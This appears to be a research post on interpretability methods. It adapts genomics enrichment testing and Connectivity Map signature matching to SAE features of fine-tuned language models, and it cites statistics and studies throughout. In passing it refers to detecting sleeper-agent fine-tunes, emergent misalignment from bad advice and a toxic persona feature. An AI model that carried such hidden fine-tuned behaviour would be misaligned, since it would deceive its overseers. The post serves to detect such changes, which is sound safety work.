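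Correlations of this kind are common in real gene sets. After removing the effects of tumour type from breast cancer data, Wu and Smyth found a positive average correlation in 96% of the sets they examined. Even in sorted blood stem cells from genetically identical mice, nearly half the sets had an inflation factor significantly above 1.

For a fine-tune, the relevant correlation is between changes in different features across training runs. Nobody appears to have measured it, but it is probably well above zero for many feature sets. One reason is that large dictionaries split one concept into several features, which are likely to change together. Another is that if a fine-tune shifts activations along one direction, every feature whose encoder overlaps with that direction changes, and a run with a slightly larger shift changes them all more.

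Wu and Smyth's remedy, CAMERA, estimates $r$ from the replicates and includes it in the test. In the notation of *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods*, lightly adapted, the statistic is

$$T=\frac{\delta}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(m-1)r}{m}+\dfrac{1}{N-m}}},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the mean score inside and outside the set, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $N$ is the size of the background. In the simulations above, CAMERA's error rate was 0.9% at the 0.01 threshold. To use it on fine-tunes, a researcher would subtract the average of the test runs from each test run, do the same for the controls, and average the correlations between the set's features in what remains.

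Unlike shuffling run labels, this can give a small p-value with only four runs of each kind, but the estimate of $r$ is noisy. With 50 features, five runs of each kind and a true correlation of 0.05, its standard deviation is about 0.035 by Wu and Smyth's approximation. The standard software avoids this noise by presetting $r$ to 0.01 unless the user asks for an estimate, as *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR* explains. The inflation factor for a set of 50 features is then only 1.49, which could be far too low if the features are near-duplicates.

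The correction also loses some sensitivity. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a test that assumes independence had found both a true gene set and a false one. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two.

### The wrong background

A gene that an experiment cannot detect cannot count as changed. Including such genes in the background makes the detectable ones look enriched for whatever they have in common. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe a study of muscle before and after bed rest. Its list of changed genes came from about 40,000 uncorrected t-tests, and the enrichment test compared that list with a standard database instead of the genes active in muscle.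 The test found enrichment for metabolism and protein pathways. These pathways do change in disused muscle, so the result looked like a confirmation. But muscle is so specialised for them that a poor list of muscle genes could have produced the same result.

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, checked 197 over-representation analyses and found that only eight described an appropriate background. They also reanalysed seven datasets in which about 38% of known genes were detectable. When they used all known genes as the background instead of only the detectable ones, the resulting lists of enriched gene sets overlapped with the correct lists by only 44% on average. In an example by Bora and colleagues, the correct background gave 207 significant pathways and the wrong one added another 601. They also tested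 random genes against the wrong background, and some gene sets, including ones related to cancer, were significant in all 100 simulations.

The same thing can happen with a feature dictionary, because most features never fire on a given set of probe prompts. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 2,000 fire on questions about cars, and 160 of those 2,000 concern vehicles. If 100 features change and eight of them concern vehicles, a test against the whole dictionary gives a p-value below 0.00001, because only about one vehicle feature would be expected by chance. Against the 2,000 active features, the expected number is eight, the same as the number found. The background should therefore include only features that fire some minimum number of times on the probe prompts in either model.

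An enrichment test cannot detect concepts that the dictionary lacks, whatever background it uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, recovered 43%. If real dictionaries have similar gaps, a fine-tune that acts on a rare concept may produce no enrichment, or an enrichment for a more common concept that overlaps with it.

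### Features that fire often

Even among detectable genes, long ones are more likely than short ones to count as changed. Sequencing machines read fragments of RNA, and a long gene yields more fragments than a short one at the same level of expression, so a change in its expression is easier to detect. Categories with many long genes therefore look enriched.

Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, correct for this length bias with a method called GOseq. It fits a curve for the chance that a gene of a given length counts as changed, then draws random gene lists using those chances instead of equal ones. In prostate cancer cells treated with a hormone, the correction replaced eight of the top 25 categories. "Membrane" fell from 16th to 702nd, and "translational elongation", whose genes are short, rose from 92nd to 8th. To check the method, Young and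 colleagues compared results for liver and kidney samples with microarray measurements of the same samples, since microarrays have no length bias. The corrected results agreed better with the microarrays, although the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.067).

The counterpart of gene length is how often a feature fires, though this is an inference. The average strength of a feature that is active on 2,000 probe tokens can be measured about ten times as precisely as that of one active on 20. Raw changes also favour frequent features. If two features are equally strong when active, a 10% rise in one that fires on every tenth token moves its overall mean 100 times as far as a 10% rise in one that fires on every thousandth. Feature sets for grammar or formatting would therefore have an advantage over a set for, say, poisons.

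Ranking by relative change may not solve the problem. Young and colleagues note that selecting genes this way can reverse the bias and favour short genes. So it makes sense to plot the share of changed features against firing rate before choosing a correction.

Mi, Di and colleagues (2012), in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*, offer a simpler remedy, which is to include gene length as a variable in a regression. For features, the model could be

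$$\log\frac{P(\text{changed}_i)}{1-P(\text{changed}_i)}=\beta_0+\beta_1 g_i+\beta_2\log f_i,$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ belongs to the set and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is its firing rate. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then measures enrichment beyond what firing rate explains. The rate should come from the original model, because training may make a feature fire more often, and correcting for the new rate would remove part of the effect under study. This regression still treats features as independent, so its p-values need the correction for correlation too.

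### Random gene lists that predict survival

When a list of genes linked to a biological process predicts how long patients live, cancer researchers often argue that the process matters in human tumours. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested lists that have no obvious connection to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, and another from the brains of mice that had lost fights. Both were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients.

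More than 90% of random lists of over 100 genes were significantly associated with breast cancer survival. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, about 60% were not significantly better than random lists of the same size at the 5% level, and 11 did worse than the median random list. The p-values were correct for testing whether a list is associated with survival at all, but since most lists are, a significant result gives little information about any particular one.

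The common cause was proliferation, or how fast the tumour's cells divide. Venet and colleagues built an index of it from genes whose expression rises and falls with a known marker of cell division in normal tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index, and adjusting for it removed almost all the associations. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because so many other genes also correlate with proliferation.

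*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the unrelated lists had fairly weak effects, came with no predicted direction, and were tested in only one group of patients. Requiring a predicted direction and a second group would eliminate many chance results. But Venet and colleagues repeated their comparison of the 47 published signatures in a second group, where only about 30% of the signatures beat the best 5% of random lists.

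A fine-tune could have its own version of proliferation. Longer answers, a new format or a general loss of coherence might each shift a large share of the dictionary's features, and then a random set of 100 features would also differ significantly from the original model. This too is an inference, but comparing each set with random sets of the same size and similar firing rates would test it.

A significant enrichment can also mislead when the baseline randomises the wrong step of the analysis. Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015), in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, studied microRNAs, small molecules that each regulate many genes. Researchers usually predict which genes a group of microRNAs targets and test those genes for enrichment. Even randomly chosen microRNAs consistently gave significant results, because predicted targets as a whole are biased towards certain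 functions. When Bleazard and colleagues used random microRNAs instead of random genes as the baseline, most of the enrichment in 44 published studies disappeared. The equivalent for a steering vector is to put random vectors through the whole analysis, since a baseline of random features would miss any bias in which features a vector can affect.

### Sensible labels from random networks

Feature labels can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the feature fires on the tokens marked in a text. For the largest model, scores on this task overlapped between the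 trained and random versions. Scores were near chance for a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. An SAE can find a feature for the word "car" in a random network because the same word always enters as the same vector. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by counting how many different tokens each feature responds to. Features in random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may find more in a trained model, but argue that a good average score for the labels doesn't prove it.

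Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, one of these baselines can learn a great deal. It keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of the Gemma model they used typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

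A set with an abstract label like "deception" may consist mostly of features for particular words. If the fine-tuned model processes the word "lie" differently, such a set may look enriched. Counting how many different tokens activate each feature in the set is an easy way to check for this problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond to emotions. They had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper recommends running the entire analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights, a model with a single block of layers reset, or a partly trained checkpoint. For a fine-tune, a control fine-tune is a better comparison than a random network, because almost any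 trained model will differ from a random one.

### Genes that respond to everything

Some genes change expression in most experiments, regardless of topic. Crow, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability of human differential gene expression*, point out that researchers rarely check whether their results are specific to the question they asked. According to *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)*, they analysed 635 comparisons and found that genes related to sex, inflammation, cellular responses and the material between cells changed often, while the housekeeping genes that every cell needs changed rarely. Crow and colleagues used this to score how likely each gene is to change in an arbitrary experiment.

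*Differential and spatial expression meta-analysis of genes identified in genome-wide association studies*, a study of depression, looked up the scores of its 12 top genes and found 11. Nine were above 0.73, so those genes may reflect some general process instead of depression. The other two, at 0.37 and 0.18, are better candidates for a specific link to depression. Toxic drugs cause a similar problem. Dying cells have much in common whatever is killing them, so two drugs with unrelated targets can look alike at high doses.

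There is some direct evidence of generic changes in language models. The control in stage-wise diffing produced features about hate and deployment even though it had no sleeper agent, and code features were common in all four of Chopra's fine-tunes. But nobody seems to have published a score like Crow's for a feature dictionary. Building one would mean fine-tuning the same model on perhaps 50 unrelated datasets, measuring every version on the same prompts, and recording how often each feature is in the 1% that change most. My first guess is that features for chat formatting, answer length and refusal would rank highest.

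A high score is a reason to be cautious about a feature but not to delete it, because a generic feature can still cause the behaviour. The score also depends on which datasets are in the collection. If half of the 50 datasets contained harmful advice, OpenAI's toxic persona feature might also look generic.

### Vague labels and a choice of stories

An enrichment test can only detect sets that someone has defined. Gene labels come largely from published research, so well-studied subjects have more of them. Venet and colleagues noted that a large catalogue of gene sets might be biased towards cancer for this reason. Labels for SAE features are probably biased in a similar way towards concepts that are easy to name, and perhaps towards those that safety researchers like to look for.

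Labels also overlap. *Functional Analysis beyond Enrichment* gives the example of "cell cycle", which is a separate entry in two major databases. A few shared genes can then produce several significant results, as they probably did for the three pathways in the p53 cancer cells. Feature sets for "deception", "manipulation" and "villains" could easily overlap in the same way. It helps to group the significant sets by the changed features they share and count each group as one finding.

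Sorting by p-value also favors broad, vague sets. Suppose 500 of 10,000 background features change. A set of 1,000 features labeled "social interaction" should contain 50 of them by chance. If it contains 70, the enrichment is 1.4-fold and the p-value is about 0.002. A set of ten features for sarcastic advice that contains three changed ones is enriched sixfold, but its p-value is about 0.01, so it ranks lower. Bora and colleagues recommend removing the sets that are not significant after correction for multiple testing, then sorting the rest by enrichment size.

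Correcting for multiple testing matters a great deal. With random gene lists, Bora and colleagues found an average of 10.4 "significant" pathways at an uncorrected threshold of 0.01, but only 0.02 after correction. Wijesooriya and colleagues found no mention of such a correction in almost half of the analyses that ran a statistical test.

Even a properly corrected list of significant categories can support several interpretations. Bleazard and colleagues say that the standard test typically gives dozens of significant categories, many of which recur in unrelated diseases. Among 40 results, someone who expects a fine-tune to make a model deceptive can probably find a label that fits, and so can someone who expects it to make the model sarcastic. The muscle study shows why a plausible interpretation is weak evidence. One way to test the interpretation is to give a colleague the results for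 the real fine-tune and for a control, without saying which is which, and ask them to pick the one trained on the data of interest.

### A short protocol

1. **Fix the sets first.** Write down the feature sets, the layer, the probe prompts and the expected direction of change before looking at any results. Twenty sets chosen for a reason are usually better than 1,000 from an automatic labeller, because the correction for multiple testing is milder.
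2. **Train matched control fine-tunes.** For a steering vector, use random vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts.
3. **Restrict the background** to features that fire often enough on the probe prompts to be measurable, and publish the list.
4. **Draw matched random features.** Compare each set with several thousand random sets of the same size and similar firing rates. This shows whether the set stands out from the rest of the dictionary, but random sets usually lack the correlations of real ones, so it cannot replace the next step.
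5. **Shuffle labels across training runs.** Six runs of each kind allow a smallest p-value of 1/462, or about 0.002, which is just enough for 20 sets under the simplest correction (0.05 divided by the number of sets). Testing 1,000 sets would take nine of each. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* warns that shuffling performs poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group, so with fewer runs CAMERA is the better choice.
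6. **Run the whole analysis on a control.** Treat one group of control fine-tunes as if it were the real one and compare it with another group trained on different harmless data. If this produces as many enriched sets as the real comparison, the enrichment says little about the property of interest.

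## Matching an unknown change to a reference library

Enrichment tests depend on the quality of the feature labels. Researchers can also look for a mechanism by comparing whole signatures. They record the signatures of many perturbations with known causes, then search this library for the closest match to the unknown change. This method requires labels for the perturbations but not for the genes or features.

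Matching helps with drugs like statins, whose signatures are misleading when read gene by gene. Cells respond in much the same way whether a statin blocks its target enzyme or they make less of that enzyme. *Functional Discovery via a Compendium of Expression Profiles* (Hughes, Marton and colleagues, 2000) reports that the signature of yeast treated with lovastatin correlated closely with that of yeast in which HMG2, a gene for the same enzyme, had been turned down. The match gives the right target and direction without an explanation of why each gene changed.

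### The yeast compendium

The library of Hughes and colleagues held 300 signatures. Of these, 276 came from strains missing one gene, 11 from strains with an essential gene turned down, and 13 from compounds that biologists already understood. All the cultures grew under the same conditions, so the signatures were comparable. Nobody knew what 69 of the deleted genes did. The team worked out roughly what eight uncharacterised genes do by finding known deletions with similar signatures and then testing the strains in the laboratory.

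A signature can be distinctive even if no single gene in it is. For example, no gene responded only to cell-wall damage, but the overall pattern still distinguished the cell-wall mutants. Most of the groups of related mutants also still appeared in an analysis that excluded every change larger than 1.5-fold.

The drug dyclonine, a common local anaesthetic, shows how a match can lead to a target. Its signature most resembled those from yeast with a disrupted pathway for ergosterol, the yeast counterpart of cholesterol. This match narrowed the search from nearly 6,000 genes to one pathway, and follow-up experiments pointed to the enzyme Erg2. Treated cells built up fecosterol, which Erg2 normally converts. Yeast with one working copy of the ERG2 gene instead of two were unusually sensitive to the drug, while yeast with one copy of other genes in the pathway were not. Extra ERG2 made the cells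 resistant. The human protein most similar to Erg2 is a receptor that affects how nerves conduct signals, which may explain the anaesthesia.

The library also produced false matches. Hughes and colleagues ran 63 control experiments, each comparing two untreated cultures of the same strain, and in 55 of them the expression of at least one gene differed twofold or more. Genes for stress responses and for making amino acids tended to fluctuate together. The team gave less weight to genes that varied widely in the controls, much as $S_i$ divides a feature's change by its variation between runs. Even so, only 11 of the 15 statistically significant clusters with more than four experiments corresponded to a shared function. The other four consisted largely of unrelated mutants that had the same background fluctuations.

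In 43% of the 300 experiments, fewer than five genes changed significantly, so those perturbations left almost no signature. Some of the deleted genes may matter only under conditions that the experiments did not include, much as some fine-tunes affect a model's behavior only when a trigger is present.

### From 164 compounds to a million profiles

*The Connectivity Map* (2006) applied the idea to human cells and drugs. Its first release covered 164 compounds, and the library later grew to 1,309. A user submits a list of genes that rose and fell in some condition, and the software scores every signature in the library from +1 (the same changes) to −1 (the opposite changes). A drug that scores negatively against a disease's signature might treat the disease by reversing those changes. Alzforum's *New Database Connects Gene Expression, Disease* describes a query with two sets of changes from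 the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The sets shared no genes, but both scored negatively against the compound DAPH, which researchers had already found to block the formation of amyloid fibrils in a test tube.

Standard measurements were too expensive for a much larger library. Subramanian, Narayan and colleagues (2017), in *A Next Generation Connectivity Map*, got the reagent cost down to about $2 per sample with a method called L1000, which measures only 978 genes. (The first author also led the GSEA paper.) They chose these "landmark" genes by grouping genes that rise and fall together in about 12,000 public profiles and taking a representative from each group. A linear regression then estimates every other gene from the landmarks:

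$$x=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{978} w_i\,l_i,$$

where $l_i$ is the level of landmark $i$ and the weights $w_i$ come from the public profiles. In a test on separate data, the estimates were accurate for 81% of the 11,350 unmeasured genes. The first release had 1.3 million profiles, covering 19,811 compounds and the silencing or overexpression of 5,075 genes.

To get a signature, the pipeline subtracts each gene's median on the same laboratory plate from its level and divides the result by the gene's usual spread there. It then combines the replicates, usually three, weighting each in proportion to the sum of its correlations with the others. Suppose replicates A and B correlate at 0.6, and C correlates with each at only 0.1. The sums are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, so the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. This limits the damage from a single bad replicate, but it doesn't help if none agree.

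### How a query gets its score

A query consists of two lists, the genes that rose and the genes that fell. For each signature in the library, the software computes a GSEA enrichment score for each list, $ES_{\text{up}}$ and $ES_{\text{down}}$. The raw connectivity score is

$$w=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(ES_{\text{up}}-ES_{\text{down}}) & \text{if the two have opposite signs,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

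If the query's rising genes cluster near the top of the library signature ($ES_{\text{up}}=0.6$) and its falling genes near the bottom ($ES_{\text{down}}=-0.4$), the score is 0.5. If both lists cluster near the top, the score is zero because the library perturbation raises both the genes that rise in the query and those that fall.

Raw scores tend to run higher in some cell lines and for some types of perturbation. The software therefore divides each score by the average size of the scores with the same sign, cell line and type of perturbation. If the raw score is 0.5 and that average is 0.25, the normalised score $c$ is 2.

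A score of 2 still isn't very informative if the library signature in question matches nearly everything, as the signature of a toxic drug might. To check for this, Subramanian and colleagues compare the same signature with a fixed collection of $N$ other queries and record their normalised scores $c_1,\dots,c_N$. They then compute

$$\tau=\mathrm{sgn}(c)\cdot\frac{100}{N}\,\#\{i:\ |c_i|<|c|\}.$$

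Tau ($\tau$) is the percentage of other queries that match this signature less strongly than the user's query does, with a minus sign if the match is negative. Suppose the user's query scores 2 against both a toxic drug and a selective one. If 600 of 1,000 other queries score lower against the toxic drug, its $\tau$ is 60. If 970 score lower against the selective drug, its $\tau$ is 97. The usual threshold for a strong match is 90.

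Tau corrects for generic responders among the perturbations in the library. It doesn't require estimating how genes are correlated, because the reference queries come from real perturbations and already have realistic correlations. However, it depends on what is in the reference collection. If half the collection were statins, a good match to a statin would get a low $\tau$.

### Finding the same drug again

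Subramanian and colleagues had good evidence that their measurements were reliable. When they measured the same RNA repeatedly, 88% of pairs of results had a correlation above 0.9. They also collected 1,143 signatures that other researchers had published for perturbations in the library. Of these, 909 (80%) matched the right perturbation with $|\tau|$ of at least 90 and passed two tests of statistical significance.

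Recovering known mechanisms was harder. For 1,902 compounds, the team checked whether perturbations with a related target scored higher than other perturbations. They used a lenient threshold of 0.6 for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. When they combined results from nine cell lines, 63% of the compounds passed, compared with an average of 45% for a single cell line. Matching compounds to classes of drugs with the same mechanism worked better. When the team tested 137 compounds that they had not used to define the classes, 48 of 54 cases matched the expected class in at least one cell line.

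One search began with the signature of silencing CSNK1A1, a gene involved in some blood cancers, and led to a previously unstudied compound, BRD-1868. In a test against 456 kinases, a class of enzymes, the compound bound only six, including the one that CSNK1A1 encodes. The binding was fairly weak, but it confirmed the mechanism predicted from the library.

Lim and Pavlidis (2021), in *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning*, used signatures of 588 compounds from the first Connectivity Map to search for the same compounds in the second, the L1000 version. This should have been an easy test for the library. For comparison, they also looked at queries that used the second map's own signatures.

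| Source of the query | Correct compound in top tenth | Correct compound first |
|---|---|---|
| Second map, 588 signatures | 83% | 53% |
| First map, 588 signatures | 17% | under 1% |
| Second map, 97 signatures at matching doses | 85% | 56% |
| First map, 97 signatures at matching doses | 38% | 12% |
| Chance | 10% | about 0.15% |

The 17% success rate is not far above the 10% that random ranking would give. It slightly understates how well the maps perform, because the doses in the main test did not always match. When the doses matched, the success rate was more than twice as high. Even then, the correct compound was outside the top tenth in most cases, and someone looking for a drug to test would rarely go that far down the list.

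The underlying signatures were the main problem. For 109 combinations of compound, dose and cell line that appear in both maps, the two signatures had an average correlation of 0.05 to 0.11, depending on how Lim and Pavlidis processed the data. Repeats within each map agreed hardly any better. A third laboratory's data could not show which map was more reliable, because its signatures disagreed with both maps for 11 of 12 shared compounds. The exception was vorinostat, the only one of the 12 on which the two maps agreed.

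The method's measurements are very reproducible but its signatures are not, probably because most of a gene's expression level has nothing to do with the drug. Suppose that ordinary differences between genes have a variance of 1, the drug's effect adds 0.01, and the noise in each sample adds 0.05. Two treated samples then correlate at $1.01/1.06$, or 0.95. Subtracting an untreated sample from each removes the ordinary differences but doubles the noise, so the two signatures correlate at only $0.01/0.11$, or 0.09. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the ones in the second map, where treated samples typically had a correlation of about 0.95.

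### When matching works

Strong effects were the best predictor of reproducible signatures. The more genes a compound changed, the better its signatures agreed, and higher doses helped if the cells responded to the drug at all. Longer queries also worked somewhat better. With the 300 most changed genes, the correct compound ranked in the top tenth in 39 of 99 searches, compared with 26 when the query had only 20 genes. When searching the second map with its own signatures failed to find a compound, searching it with the first map's signatures usually failed too. A failed self-query is therefore a useful warning, though a successful one did not guarantee that the first map's signatures would work.

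Differences in how strongly the compounds affect cells probably explain much of the gap between the 80% success rate in the L1000 paper and the 17% here. The two criteria are about equally lenient, since an unrelated signature would reach a $|\tau|$ of 90 or the top tenth roughly one time in ten. Researchers who publish a signature have usually chosen a dose and cell type that produce a response, while the maps include many compounds that barely affect the cells. In the L1000 data, only 38% of drugs were active in the average cell line.

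The two maps also give more consistent results for classes of drugs than for single drugs. One group searched the first map for compounds that promote bone formation and confirmed the top result, parbendazole, experimentally. When Lim and Pavlidis ran the same query on the second map, parbendazole ranked 142nd of 628. But several glucocorticoids, steroid drugs already known to have this effect on bone cells, were in the top 20 both times.

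Other published successes are hard to weigh because failures are less likely to be published. More than ten years after the first map's release, Lim and Pavlidis could not find a case in which it had led to a drug being used extensively for a new purpose. They recommend testing some low-ranked compounds alongside the high-ranked ones. If the ranking is informative, the low-ranked compounds should fail more often.

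### Fingerprints of fine-tuned models

Language models avoid the worst of the noise, because the original and changed versions can read exactly the same tokens. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, use this to give each fine-tuned model $f$ a single vector:

$$v_f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h^f(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big].$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the final-layer activation at the last token of prompt $x_i$. There are only $N=5$ prompts, all deliberately empty of content. The first is a standard instruction template with "Please provide a response" where the task should be, and the others are paraphrases of it. The idea came from noticing that responses to such prompts sometimes reveal a fine-tuned model's specialism. A model trained on code, for example, might answer with a function for finding prime numbers.

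The main test used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and code. Each base model had three fine-tunes per subject. The study used the silhouette score to measure how well the vectors clustered by subject. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average score was 0.61, so models with the same subject were typically about 40% as far apart as models from neighbouring groups. The raw LoRA weights scored about −0.04, so they did not cluster by subject. However, the raw weights are a weak baseline because different matrices $A$ and $B$ can have the same product.

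Generic prompts worked better than prompts about the subjects, which scored only 0.42. Szablewski and colleagues found the reverse for narrow quirks, where prompts about the quirk's subject gave the clearest signal. This difference would make sense if broad training on a subject affects nearly everything a model writes, while a narrow quirk does not. Clustering also got worse when the models within each group were trained with different learning rates. The average score fell to 0.38, and the score for Qwen fell to 0.23.

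Vectors from separate fine-tunes roughly add up. When one model was trained on both mathematics and code, its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to the sum of the two separate vectors, 0.70 to the mathematics vector alone, and 0.27 to the code vector alone. A library search would probably identify this model as a mathematics fine-tune and might miss what it learned from code. A small amount of harmful data in a large harmless dataset could go undetected in the same way.

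The experiment closest to a library search in this work compared new models, each trained on 20 examples, with the full fine-tunes. The closest match had the right subject in 13 of 15 cases. This is a good result for so little data, but each subject had only one dataset, so a match could reflect the dataset's format, length or style as easily as its subject.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, separates the two. Rane fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 datasets from five domains (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories), with two seeds per dataset. A simple classifier, trained only on fine-tunes from other datasets, then predicted the domain of each fine-tune. Its inputs were summary statistics of the weight changes, the activations on 200 neutral prompts, or the models' replies to those prompts.

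| Evidence | Correct domain, new dataset | 95% interval | Correct dataset, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19–64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 42–81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42–86% | 94% |
| Chance | 20% | | 6% |

Recognising a familiar dataset was almost trivial, even when a third run used a fresh sample of examples. Recognising the domain from an unfamiliar dataset was much harder. The study's pilot had reached 100% accuracy, but a control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was only recognising datasets it had already seen. Matches in a library of fine-tunes could mislead in the same way if the test models were trained on the same datasets as the library's entries.

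The comparison between activations and outputs is weak evidence, because the intervals are wide and Rane's activation statistics record the size of the activations at each layer but not their direction, which discards most of what Delta Activations uses. The classifier's errors are more informative. From activations, it labelled four of the eight medical fine-tunes as stories and three of the eight story fine-tunes as medical, probably because both kinds of dataset consist of English prose, so it appears to have relied partly on the form of the text.

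### Topic or mechanism

None of this shows that similar fingerprints mean similar mechanisms. The groups in both studies differ in the topic of their training text, and a model trained on medical text will become more likely to write medical text. Xu and colleagues also measure activations at the last token of the final layer, just before the model converts them into next-token probabilities. A difference there mostly reflects what the model is about to write, not how it came to write it. The vectors did cluster slightly better at two-thirds of the model's depth (0.64), so the clustering doesn't depend on using the final layer.

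A better test would vary the topic and the behaviour separately. It could compare four fine-tunes, trained on wrong car advice, correct car advice, wrong health advice and correct health advice. If the closest match to the wrong car advice is the correct car advice, the fingerprint reflects the topic. If the closest match is the wrong health advice, the fingerprint reflects something nearer to the cause of the misalignment. I suspect raw Delta Activations would match by topic, since the two car datasets share their questions and vocabulary.

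Subtracting controls first might fix this. One would compare

$$v_{\text{wrong cars}}-v_{\text{correct cars}}\quad\text{with}\quad v_{\text{wrong health}}-v_{\text{correct health}}.$$

If the effects of topic and behaviour roughly add, taking the difference cancels the topic's effect. Wang and colleagues found related persona features behind several kinds of bad advice, so there is reason to expect a match. However, each difference needs its own control runs, because reusing one control for a whole library would make all the entries resemble each other. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three unrelated vectors of equal length, then $a-c$ and $b-c$ have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain $-c$.

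### A connectivity map of fine-tunes

The yeast compendium was useful because Hughes and colleagues had deleted the genes themselves, so they knew what caused each signature. Most public fine-tunes come with at best a description of the training data, and collections such as LoraHub, which has about 200 fine-tunes, are organised for reuse. A library for finding mechanisms would need entries whose internal cause is known. The simplest would be models steered along a single feature, at several strengths, and models with one feature switched off. If an unknown fine-tune matched the entry for a raised sarcasm feature much better than any other, this would suggest that the fine-tune works by raising that feature.

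Entries made by fine-tuning need more care, because the label may not describe what produced the signature. Subramanian and colleagues found this problem with short RNA molecules that silence genes. Two molecules aimed at the same gene had signatures only slightly more alike than a random pair. Molecules aimed at different genes were much more alike if they shared a short stretch of sequence, which made them silence the same unintended genes, so the library had mostly recorded side effects. To fix this, they used several molecules for each gene and kept what the signatures had in common. For fine-tunes, the equivalent is to train on several unrelated datasets for each behaviour, because two datasets with the same prompt template may produce similar signatures even if they are meant to train different behaviours.

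Each dataset also needs training runs with several seeds, including one run kept out of the library as a test query. If the held-out run does not match the other runs on the same dataset, the entry is too weak to use, and users should know that before they rely on it.

Signatures may also depend on the base model. Only 26% of the compounds active in at least three cell lines had highly similar signatures across the L1000 panel, so there is little reason to assume that a signature from Llama will apply to Qwen. Delta Activations did carry over between two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with a score of 0.39. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, which cannot be subtracted or compared directly. For those models, Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigns to a fixed set of continuations, and recovered four of five subjects. This method works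 across any models but describes only their outputs. To identify mechanisms, it seems more practical to build a separate library for each widely used base model, with the same prompts, layers and feature dictionary throughout.

The cost would be modest by the standards of AI research. A library of 100 causes, with three datasets per cause, three seeds per dataset and two base models, would require 1,800 training runs. Rane's study produced 36 fine-tunes with a $30 limit on cloud computing, or less than a dollar each. At that rate, 1,800 runs would cost about $1,500, though models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would cost at least several times more.

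Before anyone relies on such a library, a second team should try to reproduce part of it. They would train, say, 50 of the same perturbations with their own code, learning rates and data samples, then check how highly the right entries rank in the original library. The drop in the Delta Activations score when learning rates varied suggests that this would be harder than a test within one laboratory. Some of the queries should have causes that are missing from the library. Every search returns a closest match, so these queries would show how high $\tau$ can get when the right entry isn't there.

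## Testing whether a changed feature causes the behaviour

A signature, an enriched feature set or a close match in a library can suggest which features are responsible for a change, but testing this requires an intervention. A feature that becomes more active after fine-tuning may cause the new behaviour, or it may result from that behaviour, as when crime features fire after the model has written "rob a bank". It may also have no influence on the behaviour and become more active because of another effect of the training, such as shorter answers.

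To test whether feature $i$ is sufficient for the behaviour, researchers add its direction $d_i$ to the original model's activations and see whether the behaviour appears. To test whether it is necessary, they remove it from the changed model and see whether the behaviour stops:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,d_i\quad\text{(add)},\qquad h\leftarrow h-z_i\,d_i\quad\text{(remove)}.$$

A feature can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, for example when a fine-tune raises two features and either can produce the behaviour alone.

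Many studies replace the second test with negative steering, which subtracts a fixed multiple of $d_i$ at every token, whether or not the feature is active there. This can push the model well past where removing the feature would leave it. Pushing a model hard away from sarcasm might stop it from giving criminal advice even if sarcasm had nothing to do with the advice, so stopping the behaviour this way is weaker evidence of necessity than it looks.

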